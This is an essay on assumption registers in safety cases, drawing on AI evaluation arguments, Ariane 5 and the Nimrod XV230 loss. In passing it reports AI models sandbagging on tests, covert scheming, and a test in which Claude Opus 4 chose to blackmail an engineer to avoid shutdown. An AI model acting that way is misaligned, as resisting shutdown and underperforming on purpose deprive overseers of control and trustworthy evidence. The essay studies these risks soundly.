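# Mandatory assumption registers in safety cases: whether they expose buried premises or become boilerplate

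## Safety cases, assumptions and registers

A safety case uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer from outside the writing team judges whether the argument holds, and a board or regulator then decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Disasters spread it further, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, aviation, medicine and defence now use safety cases too, and since 2024 researchers and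 some companies have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, argument, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million a year of causing an event that kills a thousand people. The argument starts from the top-level claim that the system meets these objectives and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test result, an expert judgement or other evidence to support it. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as which version of the system is covered, who may use it and for how long. A list of tests that the developer ran is not a safety case without an explanation of why passing them makes the system safe. The reviewer is to treat the system as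 unsafe until someone supplies a convincing explanation.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which the scope defines by reference to the user's guide. For each recorded hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar, infection), the argument is meant to show that the maker has dealt with it. If the record omits a hazard, every claim about a recorded hazard could be true and the pump could still kill someone. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the list of hazards is complete, and testing how the pump handles a listed hazard provides no evidence for that premise.

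That premise is an assumption, which means the argument relies on it without proving it. Assumptions enter at the steps from lower claims to higher ones. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) states that a higher claim follows if the claims below it and the related assumptions hold. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s account of argument underlies the notations that safety engineers use, called the reason that links data to a claim a "warrant" and whatever supports the warrant "backing". An assumption is very often a warrant without backing. Some assumptions matter little. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would overturn or seriously weaken the top-level claim.

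### The cyberattack example

A developer who wants to release an AI model might argue that it cannot materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack, because it failed a set of test tasks. In an inability argument like this one, the case for safety is that the model lacks the capability to do the harm, whatever its safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such an argument in detail, stage by stage, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

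The developer begins with the top-level claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides the risk into scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without technical expertise finding and exploiting software flaws in critical national infrastructure. For each scenario the developer picks test tasks as proxies for the real attack. In the template these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a target system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests discovering flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how people at different skill levels score without the model's help. The claim stands if the model does not raise the non-expert's score to that of the next tier up, a cybersecurity apprentice.

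Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, name three assumptions on which evaluations of this kind depend: that the threats considered are complete, that failure on the test tasks implies failure on the real task, and that elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full capability. The role of each is plainest when the reasoning runs backwards from the harm:

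- If the model could materially help a novice (H), it would do so by one of the routes considered: H → R₁ or R₂ or … Rₙ.
- If it could help by route Rᵢ, it would be able to do the matching test tasks: Rᵢ → Tᵢ.
- If it were able to do those tasks, the testers would have seen it do them: Tᵢ → Oᵢ.
- The testers saw no such success on any route: not Oᵢ, for every i.
- Therefore the model cannot materially help a novice: not H.

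The logic is valid, but testing supplies only the fourth line. The three arrows are the assumptions, and if any of them fails, the conclusion loses its support even though the test results remain accurate.

Each can fail in ordinary ways. Goemans and colleagues would let the developer test only the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that fails those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This assumes that what is hard for people is hard for the model. They also note that governments may keep some methods of attack secret. Failing the test is weak evidence that a model can't do the real task if the damage can be done without the tested skill, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to choose tasks at which its model does badly. Elicitation can fall short because better prompts, added software tools or further training can raise a model's score a great deal, and a well-funded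 attacker may have training data that the testers lack. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop applying as systems became more capable, and in cybersecurity they no longer apply to the strongest models of 2026. The example is still useful because it has a simple structure and few assumptions.

### Why assumptions are easy to miss

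Assumptions are easy to overlook in a safety case because they are scattered through it. In the standard procedure for building an argument, which Hawkins adopts from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, the author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, and writes down the assumptions behind that strategy. The author then repeats these steps for each smaller claim, so assumptions appear at every level. The full case can be so large that authors commonly give readers a summary report instead. Hawkins adds that many authors mix the argument about risk with material about staff competence or process quality, which makes the core of the argument hard to find.

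Wording can also hide assumptions. Goemans and colleagues show theirs in a diagram, as is common in safety cases, but they describe three different claims as "left as an assumption unsupported by evidence". The first, that conventional and novel cyberattacks together make up all cyberattacks, is true by definition. The second is that they have found every relevant aspect of the test tasks, and the third is that poor testing technique and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. Either of these could be false, and an error in the third would undo the whole case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety engineers, states that a claim asserted without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. Only the first claim meets that standard, but readers can't tell this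 from the wording because all three are described in the same way.

### Defeaters, caveats and hazards

Safety documents contain several other kinds of entry that look like assumptions. One is the defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater, worded as an "unless" clause, is unexpected wind shear at higher altitudes. The paper includes incorrect assumptions among the sources of defeaters. The cyber case, for example, depends on the assumption that elicitation was adequate. If a critic replies that hostile states have private collections of software flaws on which to train the model further, that reply is a defeater because it gives a reason to doubt the assumption.

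Only some defeaters target assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group distinguishes rebutting a claim with evidence for the opposite conclusion from undercutting it with facts that break the reasoning. A trial in which novices used the model to break into a realistic network would rebut the cyber case, while proof that real attackers never need the tested skill would undercut it. A defeater can also fail. In the group's worked example, someone challenges the claim "all threats have been identified" by producing a threat missing from the list, and the author answers that the threat is unrealistic where the system operates.

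A caveat is a limit on use, such as "Release this model only through a monitored service", whereas an assumption describes how things are. A safety case that relies on a caveat also assumes that people will obey it. According to ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, a project may sometimes pass a milestone with incomplete safety information if it attaches caveats. The responsible official should then ask how users will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, and whether several limits might interact badly.

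A hazard is a potential source of harm, and engineers track hazards in a hazard log along with the actions meant to control them. The log for the cyber case might include the model's skill at finding software flaws. It would not naturally include the possibility that the tests measured that skill badly, because that is a weakness in the argument and not itself a source of harm. A developer with an excellent hazard log can therefore still have a poor understanding of what its safety case assumes.

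### What a register looks like

An assumption register is a maintained list of the assumptions in a safety case. Defence projects in Britain already use a similar list, the Master Data and Assumptions List. ASEMS Online advises that people with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree any assumption that evidence cannot replace, and should do so early. A separate list lets them do this well before the main report is ready. One such list, *Master Data Assumption List (MDAL)* (2016), is an appendix to a contract for safety support. Its columns include each entry's source or justification, owner, status and review date, the confidence in its accuracy, and the impact if it is wrong. Another column is for inputs to the cost model, so these lists serve project planning as much as safety.

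A minimal register needs only one row per assumption, showing what depends on the assumption, what supports it and who is responsible for it. For the cyberattack example, it might look like this.

| Assumption | Step that relies on it | Support | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scenarios tested include every route by which the model could materially help a novice | From "no help in these scenarios" to "no unacceptable cyber risk" | Published threat research; advice from a national cybersecurity agency | Head of threat modelling | Open |
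| A model that fails both sets of capture-the-flag tasks cannot help a non-expert find or exploit real flaws | From test tasks to real attacks | Expert opinion; scores of human participants | Head of evaluations | Partly supported |
| The testers brought out as much capability as a likely attacker could | From observed scores to actual capability | Further training of the model; outside review of test transcripts | Head of evaluations | Review when new tools appear |

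The format of an assumption list guarantees little about its content. The *CSAT Master Data Assumptions List*, another Ministry of Defence document, states that 36 people will receive training in year one and 36 in year three, which anyone can check by counting. The *Explosive Vapour Detection Device (EVDD) Master Data and Assumption List* includes the assumption that the chosen contractor's facilities have appropriate health and safety policies. That assumption is boilerplate, wording so general that it could appear unchanged in a document for another system or company.

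### What "mandatory" can mean

The force of a requirement to keep a register depends on who imposes it. Parliament or a regulator can impose it by law, as Britain did for offshore safety cases with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. A standard can also require a register, but it binds a company only once the company adopts it or a customer or regulator insists on it. Feakins and colleagues cite ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, as the kind of framework that car makers have and frontier AI lacks. A contract can require a register too, which is how the 2016 defence list came to be an appendix. Finally, a company can impose the requirement on itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their published safety frameworks, which each can rewrite when it likes.

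A duty to produce a safety case is also different from a duty to list its assumptions separately. Existing AI rules that impose the first, such as the EU's on managing risk, leave open whether the second applies. Penalties also vary between arrangements that would all count as mandatory. Buhl and colleagues explain that in nuclear power and rail, the operator gets no licence until the regulator approves its safety case. They also describe a much weaker arrangement for AI, in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator has no power to block a release or punish a poor one.

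### The dispute

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The hope behind any such rule is that reviewers can challenge an assumption once it is listed. The fear is that companies will fill the list with boilerplate and defensive entries meant to avoid later blame, and that a tidy register will then make a weak safety case look sound. Hawkins reports the same complaint about safety cases themselves, that organisations treat them as a paperwork exercise.

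Much of this disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is whether authors can list assumptions they have not noticed. The developer in the example can easily write "we have considered all relevant threats", but that entry will leave out any route of attack the developer has overlooked. The second is whether required entries stay specific under pressure from lawyers and deadlines, or whether "testers brought out as much capability as a likely attacker could" shrinks over successive releases to "testing was appropriate". The third is whether anyone challenges the entries. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) holds that a completed documentation checklist is not enough and that contested assumptions warrant independent assessment. An independent assessor would have to question the entry on elicitation, and would need access to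 the model and the authority to make the developer test again.

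## The case for requiring a register

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a much heavier penalty than a repeat test for failing outside review. A developer whose safety case rests on evaluations would have to publish a list of the assumptions behind them and justify each one, and third-party experts would judge the justifications. Development would stop if the developer supplied no list or the experts found a justification inadequate, just as it would if the evaluations revealed a danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. The developer could withhold an entry from the public only if publishing it would be unsafe, for instance because it would alert attackers to a new kind of threat.

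The rule follows from the fact that a model can fail a test and still be able to do harm, as in the cyberattack example. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), explains that a model's success at a task gives evaluators a lower bound on its capabilities, but its failure doesn't give them an upper bound. Developers should therefore keep running evaluations even where they can't justify the assumptions, since the results may still reveal a danger, but in that case they should not cite a clean result as evidence of safety.

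### Ten assumptions and how many can be justified

Three of the assumptions concern existing models: the list of threats is complete, the test tasks are valid, and elicitation is adequate. These are the same three as in the cyberattack example. Barnett and Thiergart's verdict on each depends on whether a person is misusing the model or the model is acting on its own.

For misuse, evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers. Their list of threats is complete enough if it covers every route that malicious people could find, although that is a hard standard when the attacker may be a state. Their test tasks are good proxies if they understand the attack as well as the attackers do. Their elicitation is adequate if they have better access to the model than attackers do, for example if they can fine-tune it and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored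 access. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify all three claims.

Testers of an autonomous model have no human opponent to use as a benchmark. The model might think of threats that no person has, or cause harm without using the skill that was tested. Testers would have to elicit nearly the full extent of its capabilities, not just what an attacker could elicit. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions about proxies and elicitation for such a model, and they expect the assumption about threats to be much harder to justify than it is for misuse.

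The other seven assumptions concern models that don't exist yet. Some models may be dangerous even to create, because someone could steal them or they could escape containment, so developers need forecasts. The usual plan is to look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when a model shows them.

| Assumption about future models | Can a developer justify it? (Barnett and Thiergart's view in 2024) |
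|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant threat from the next models | Misuse: perhaps later, but threat modelling is too immature now. Autonomy: not feasible |
| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| A model must gain the precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones | Not rigorously, though some sequences are predictable, such as basic programming before complicated back-doored code |
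| Testers bring out the precursor capabilities adequately | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is large enough for testers to notice and stop | No. Nobody can predict the size of the gap, or whether there is one |
| The developer tracks everything that raises capability, including data quality and algorithms as well as computing power | Perhaps, especially if developers have to report these honestly |
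| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet. Forecasters have no track record, and there may be few generations of models on which to build one |

For harm by an autonomous model, input tracking is the only one of the ten assumptions that a developer might be able to justify today. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions lack good justification at present, and they argue that development should halt where the justification is inadequate. Under that rule, no developer could continue building frontier models on the basis of evaluations that found no autonomous danger.

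A legislator who finds the halt too severe could still require the list and its review. Most of the argument for a register would still apply, because it concerns what people can learn from a written entry. Barnett and Thiergart's verdicts are judgements they reached by reasoning, without experiments. Although they advocate listing assumptions, they don't claim that their own list is complete.

### How an entry could expose a premise

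Members of the same team can understand an unwritten assumption differently, and writing a register entry forces the author to commit to one meaning. For example, if the entry is "testers brought out as much capability as a likely attacker could", the author has to decide who the likely attacker is. If it is someone with monitored access to the released model, the safety case also depends on keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) secret, and would no longer hold if they were stolen or published.

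Writing assumptions down also guards against forgetting them. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book from an American policy research institute, traces many of organisations' unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) adapts RAND's method to engineering. In her view the extra work is modest, because developers already consider most of the relevant assumptions during design but don't record them as assumptions.

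Writing a premise down gives reviewers a specific claim to check. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of scheming, meaning that it could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The safety case stated the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". From this DeepMind inferred that a misaligned model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind labelled the evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees.

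The reviewers then chose two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion. Knight's loss falls below it, which makes CrowdStrike the better example. Both incidents were accidents, so they show how much damage one change can do when ordinary controls fail, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. Even so, the reviewers could look for counter-examples only because DeepMind had stated the premise. DeepMind stated it in the body of the argument, without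 a separate register, so it remains unclear how much a register would add.

A named owner gives the reviewer someone to question. Leveson describes how two people in charge of the same process can each think the other is handling a task, so neither does it. She would give each monitored assumption a method of checking it, a time for the check, an action to take if the assumption has failed, and a person responsible for following through. The organisation should agree on the action beforehand, because people tend to explain away warnings that arrive at an inconvenient moment. She adds that the responsible person may need to be outside the project's management. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, an audit two years before the 1984 gas disaster noted most of the practices that led directly to it, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. A named owner there would also have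 needed the money and power to act.

An entry can also go out of date, and writing it down lets people check it when circumstances change. Leveson's main example is TCAS II, the device that warns airline pilots of a possible mid-air collision. It has to protect two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots, based on the assumption that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600. If a faster airliner enters service, engineers can trace which parts of the design depend on the old figure. Another requirement assumes a maximum traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers expected traffic to reach that level by 1990 and not to exceed it for 20 years, so engineers can tell from the entry roughly when to recheck it. The designers also assumed that the other aircraft won't make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the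 escape, but unmanned aircraft could make that false even if nobody alters TCAS.

Leveson recorded these assumptions while taking part in the certification of TCAS II. She reports that the effort was reasonable, though she calls this evidence anecdotal. When she and others applied an early version of the method to safety management in NASA's shuttle programme, they listed 250 potential risks. The programme was already collecting 600 metrics a month.

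### Ariane 5

The loss of the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, on 4 June 1996 is the leading example of an assumption that many people had accepted and few could see. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) cites media reports of a half-billion-dollar loss.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software, which came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, converted a value related to horizontal velocity, called horizontal bias, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value went over the limit. The processor then shut down, as the specification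 required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The Ariane 5 project kept the feature so that the two rockets could use common software.

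Engineers had considered this kind of error. They wanted to keep the computer's workload to 80 per cent of its capacity, which discouraged them from protecting every conversion. An analysis found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was wrong for horizontal bias on Ariane 5. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

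The source code did not mention the justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The Board concluded that the sheer amount of project documentation had left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision together, so ownership of it was also spread among them.

The Board's remedies resemble a compulsory register. It observed that the specification did not state the operating restrictions that resulted from how the engineers had built the software. In its view, such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. The Board also demanded that the project identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software and its justification documents about the values supplied by the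 equipment, and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use (European Space Agency, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). It wanted reviews to include people from outside the project and to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that someone had carried out the checks.

### Would a list have saved the rocket?

One objection is that the assumption was already written down. Jézéquel and Meyer, who use the accident to argue for stating such limits explicitly, write that the limit appeared "in an obscure part of a document". If reviewers overlooked it there, they could have overlooked it in a register too.

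It is uncertain how clearly anyone had written down the limit. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, points out that the Board's wording is ambiguous on this. The Board describes a missing justification for leaving an error unhandled, which is different from a plain requirement that horizontal bias must fit into 16 bits. If no document stated the limit plainly, a mandatory declaration would have given reviewers new information. If one did, the case for a register depends on the register being easier to find and read than that document.

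Garlington, an engineer of flight-control software, criticised Jézéquel and Meyer's proposal to write the limit into the code as a formal condition. Most of his objections also apply to a register. The author would have to include the condition and word it correctly, although the team thought the event improbable. The reviewers would need the right expertise, and they would have to read the place where the condition was written, give it enough attention among many others, and have the data to test it. If each of these five steps had an illustrative, independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Garlington also shows that the condition Jézéquel and Meyer offered as a model was faulty, even though they wrote it knowing which variable had caused the rocket's failure. It treated horizontal bias as an integer before the conversion, when it was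 a floating-point number, and it set no lower limit.

A proponent can reply that a short separate list is much easier to use than a mention in a large archive. A declaration covering the unprotected conversions in this unit would have had three rows. The row for horizontal bias might have read "stays within the 16-bit limit for 40 seconds after lift-off on the Ariane 4 trajectory". An engineer preparing the unit for Ariane 5 would have had good reason to question the words "Ariane 4 trajectory". A list this short answers the complaint about the volume of documents and makes Garlington's third and fourth steps, reading the entry and giving it enough attention, considerably more likely.

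But a list stays short only if someone decides which assumptions to leave out. The Board wrote that reviews in a programme of this size deal with thousands of problems, and listing all the implicit assumptions in the flight software, as it demanded, would have produced a long document. The engineers had already judged this assumption safe and left the variable unprotected, and the same misjudgement could have kept the assumption off a shorter list.

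A fixed rule for inclusion would avoid that problem. If the register must list every unprotected conversion, it will include horizontal bias even if the author thinks that conversion is unlikely to fail. Leveson recommends a general rule of this sort, which is to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Such a rule makes the list longer, so it works better for a single device with a few well-defined limits than for a whole launcher.

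A list would not have supplied the trajectory data either. Garlington doubts that a reviewer with many conditions to check would have challenged a decision that all the partners had accepted. The Board recommended both declaring limitations and putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements. It also found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault without any list. In 1992 the project had decided not to use the real units in its full-flight simulations.

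A declaration would therefore probably have exposed the fault if a fixed rule had required it to list horizontal bias and someone who knew the Ariane 5 trajectory had read it. This claim is narrower than the Board's. The example also favours registers, because the assumption was a numerical limit that engineers could compare with a predicted flight path. Someone reviewing the claim that elicitation was adequate has no similar prediction to check it against.

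### Why proponents want compulsion

If a register helps developers find their own mistakes, they have a reason to keep one without being told to, but publishing it can put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers have equally weak evidence that their elicitation was adequate. One publishes an entry marked "partly supported" and the other publishes nothing. Journalists and customers can quote a weakness of the first developer's model but not of the second's, although the models are equally risky. Customers could treat silence as a bad sign, but they would need to know what a complete list should contain, and few of them do.

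Anthropic had a similar experience in May 2025, over test results rather than assumptions. In a 120-page safety report on its model Claude Opus 4, it disclosed that the model, in a fictional scenario, had often chosen to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. She predicted that other companies would probably disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Her examples of reticence don't support this prediction, because they came before the backlash. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a report in April. The episode is good evidence that candour can provoke a backlash, but not that other companies respond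 by disclosing less. The headline of *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, is consistent with Goldman's prediction, though a decline could have other causes.

DeepMind's experience with its scheming safety case is closer to what a register would involve. The company set out its premises more explicitly than most developers do, and a published critique then described faults in those premises. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that such criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future.

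A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of saying nothing. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, a Californian bill on frontier AI. Without the bill, it wrote, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas the bill would make disclosure "mandatory, not optional". Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because, by its own account, it already followed the practices the bill would require. The new burden would fall mainly on companies that did not, though this is also how a rule meant to equalise competition is supposed to work. Developers outside the law's jurisdiction could still stay silent.

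As Anthropic describes it, SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but not a list of assumptions. Developers can meet requirements like these while leaving their premises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks on this point because the framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't specify them. Proponents of a register would require developers to list their assumptions as well.

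A requirement alone makes every developer produce a list, but a developer that writes frank entries may still look worse than one that writes vague entries or leaves out damaging assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart's rule addresses vagueness by giving an inadequate justification the same consequence as a missing list, but this works only if the experts are strict with vague entries. A developer that admits it can't justify an assumption stops its own project at once, while a rival with a plausible-sounding justification might get through.

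## The case that a requirement produces boilerplate

Sceptics expect most developers to behave like that rival. They accept that a frank, specific entry could expose a bad premise, but doubt that a legal duty will produce many such entries or that reviewers will find them. Authors can pad a register with trivial entries with almost no effort, and can word the serious ones to protect themselves. Reviewers then have little time to read a long list, and eventually both sides treat the register as a form to complete. Something close to this happened in the Royal Air Force, which lost an aircraft and everyone on board to a fire hazard already recorded in the aircraft's safety case.

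### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, was flying to southern Afghanistan with 14 people on board when it refuelled from a tanker in mid-air. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the first fire and smoke warnings came about 90 seconds after the aircraft had received 22,000 pounds of fuel. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing everyone on board.

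The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the wider causes of the loss of Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the pipes were at 400 degrees.

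Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

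BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard 73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff gave the impression that they had finished the task and deliberately did not tell the customer how many hazards remained open. The customer's project team could have found out from the reports but did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated Hazard 73 "Tolerable". Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrod fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

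Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed the safety case's failure largely on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case relied on this assumption, which was a poor one. The refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so only about 15 of those years were flown with the design that BAE was assessing. There had also been warnings during the 30 years, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

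Haddon-Cave went on to list twelve faults in military safety cases generally. The documents were too long and obscurely worded, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Those for older aircraft drew on design documents from decades earlier and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age and wear. Project teams routinely outsourced the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, left out the people who flew and maintained it, and paid sums out of proportion to the risks. The writers aimed to comply with a rule and to show that the aircraft was safe, and did not ask what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but neglected the substance, and the finished documents sat unused on shelves.

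The Nimrod safety case recorded hazards, which differ from assumptions, and the review contains no direct evidence about assumption registers. But the two kinds of list have similar columns and depend on similar people to fill them in and read them. Hazard 73 was accurately listed as "Open", but this led nobody to take effective action. The first row of the cyberattack register would have the same status.

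### Trivial entries are cheap

An author can write "the test computers were working normally" in a minute, and reviewers are unlikely to demand further work because of it. Supporting an entry on whether elicitation was adequate might take weeks of testing. If managers and regulators judge diligence by the number of entries, trivial entries earn more credit per hour of work. Haddon-Cave found a commercial version of this incentive among defence consultants, who often produced bulk to justify their invoices and to give a report what he called a "thud factor". A frontier AI developer that writes its own register has no invoice to justify, but it may also benefit from looking thorough.

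People can pad a safety case in good faith. Hawkins describes authors who add potentially relevant material "just in case", and attributes the Nimrod safety case's lack of focus on risk partly to this habit. A mandatory register would encourage the habit if the regulator could punish a developer for omitting an assumption but not for including an unnecessary one. Leveson's test for inclusion, whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, would remove some of the padding, but not the entry about the test computers, because computers can plausibly fail.

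Tim Kelly, whose procedure for building safety arguments Hawkins adopts, described the result in his article "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave summarises as a set of seven traps. In one, safety cases become routine and present a lot of detail that may impress a reader without forming an argument.

### Defensive entries

Some entries take more effort to write and are worse for the reviewer. A developer might list the assumption "users will comply with the terms of service", or "attackers have no methods beyond those publicly known on the date of testing". Both are real assumptions, but the reviewer learns nothing from either entry about how likely users are to comply or what secret methods a state might have. If the model later helps someone cause harm, the developer can point to the entry and say it had stated the limits of its claim.

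Two of Kelly's traps produce entries of this kind. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which developers avoid an uncomfortable truth because redesigning the system would be too expensive, and instead explain why a part that doesn't quite work is acceptable. The other is the approximation to the truth, in which an author claims that the project has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and cites a hazard log that doesn't fully support the claim. A developer could do the same with a register by writing "elicitation followed best practice" and citing a long technical appendix.

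Many of the Nimrod's open hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work. Whatever its author intended, such a recommendation works as a defensive entry, because it shows that somebody raised the matter but leaves unclear what the work is, who should do it and whether the aircraft should keep flying in the meantime. It gave BAE little protection, as the review held three of the company's managers primarily responsible for BAE's part in the failure. But that judgement came only after 14 deaths and an independent inquiry, so an author who expects no inquiry may still find such wording useful.

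Legal protection is also one of the reasons people give for writing safety cases. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, repeats seven claims about the value of safety cases that an earlier review drew from the literature and interviews. One is that they are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence, which means showing that an organisation took reasonable care. A document written for that purpose has to satisfy a court or an insurer, and it might do so without helping an engineer find a mistake.

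### Critical entries lost among many

Sceptics object that trivial and defensive entries use up the reviewer's time as well as the author's. A regulator could tolerate them if they wasted only the author's time.

Illustration 1 uses invented numbers. A reviewer has time to examine 20 entries properly, and 5 of the assumptions in the register are critical. If the register has 20 entries, the reviewer examines all 5. If it has 200 entries in no particular order and the reviewer picks 20 at random, the expected number of critical entries examined is 20 × 5/200 = 0.5, and the chance of examining none is about 59 per cent. If exactly one of the five is false, the reviewer has a one in ten chance of examining it.

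Reviewers do not choose entries at random. An experienced one would skim the titles and stop at the word "elicitation". If skimming makes a critical entry four times as likely to attract attention as a trivial one, the reviewer would examine about 1.6 of the five critical entries on average, which is better than random choice but still leaves most of them unread. An author can also hide a weak assumption by giving it a dull title, so skimming works best when authors are trying to help. Ranking the entries or limiting their number would change these figures a great deal.

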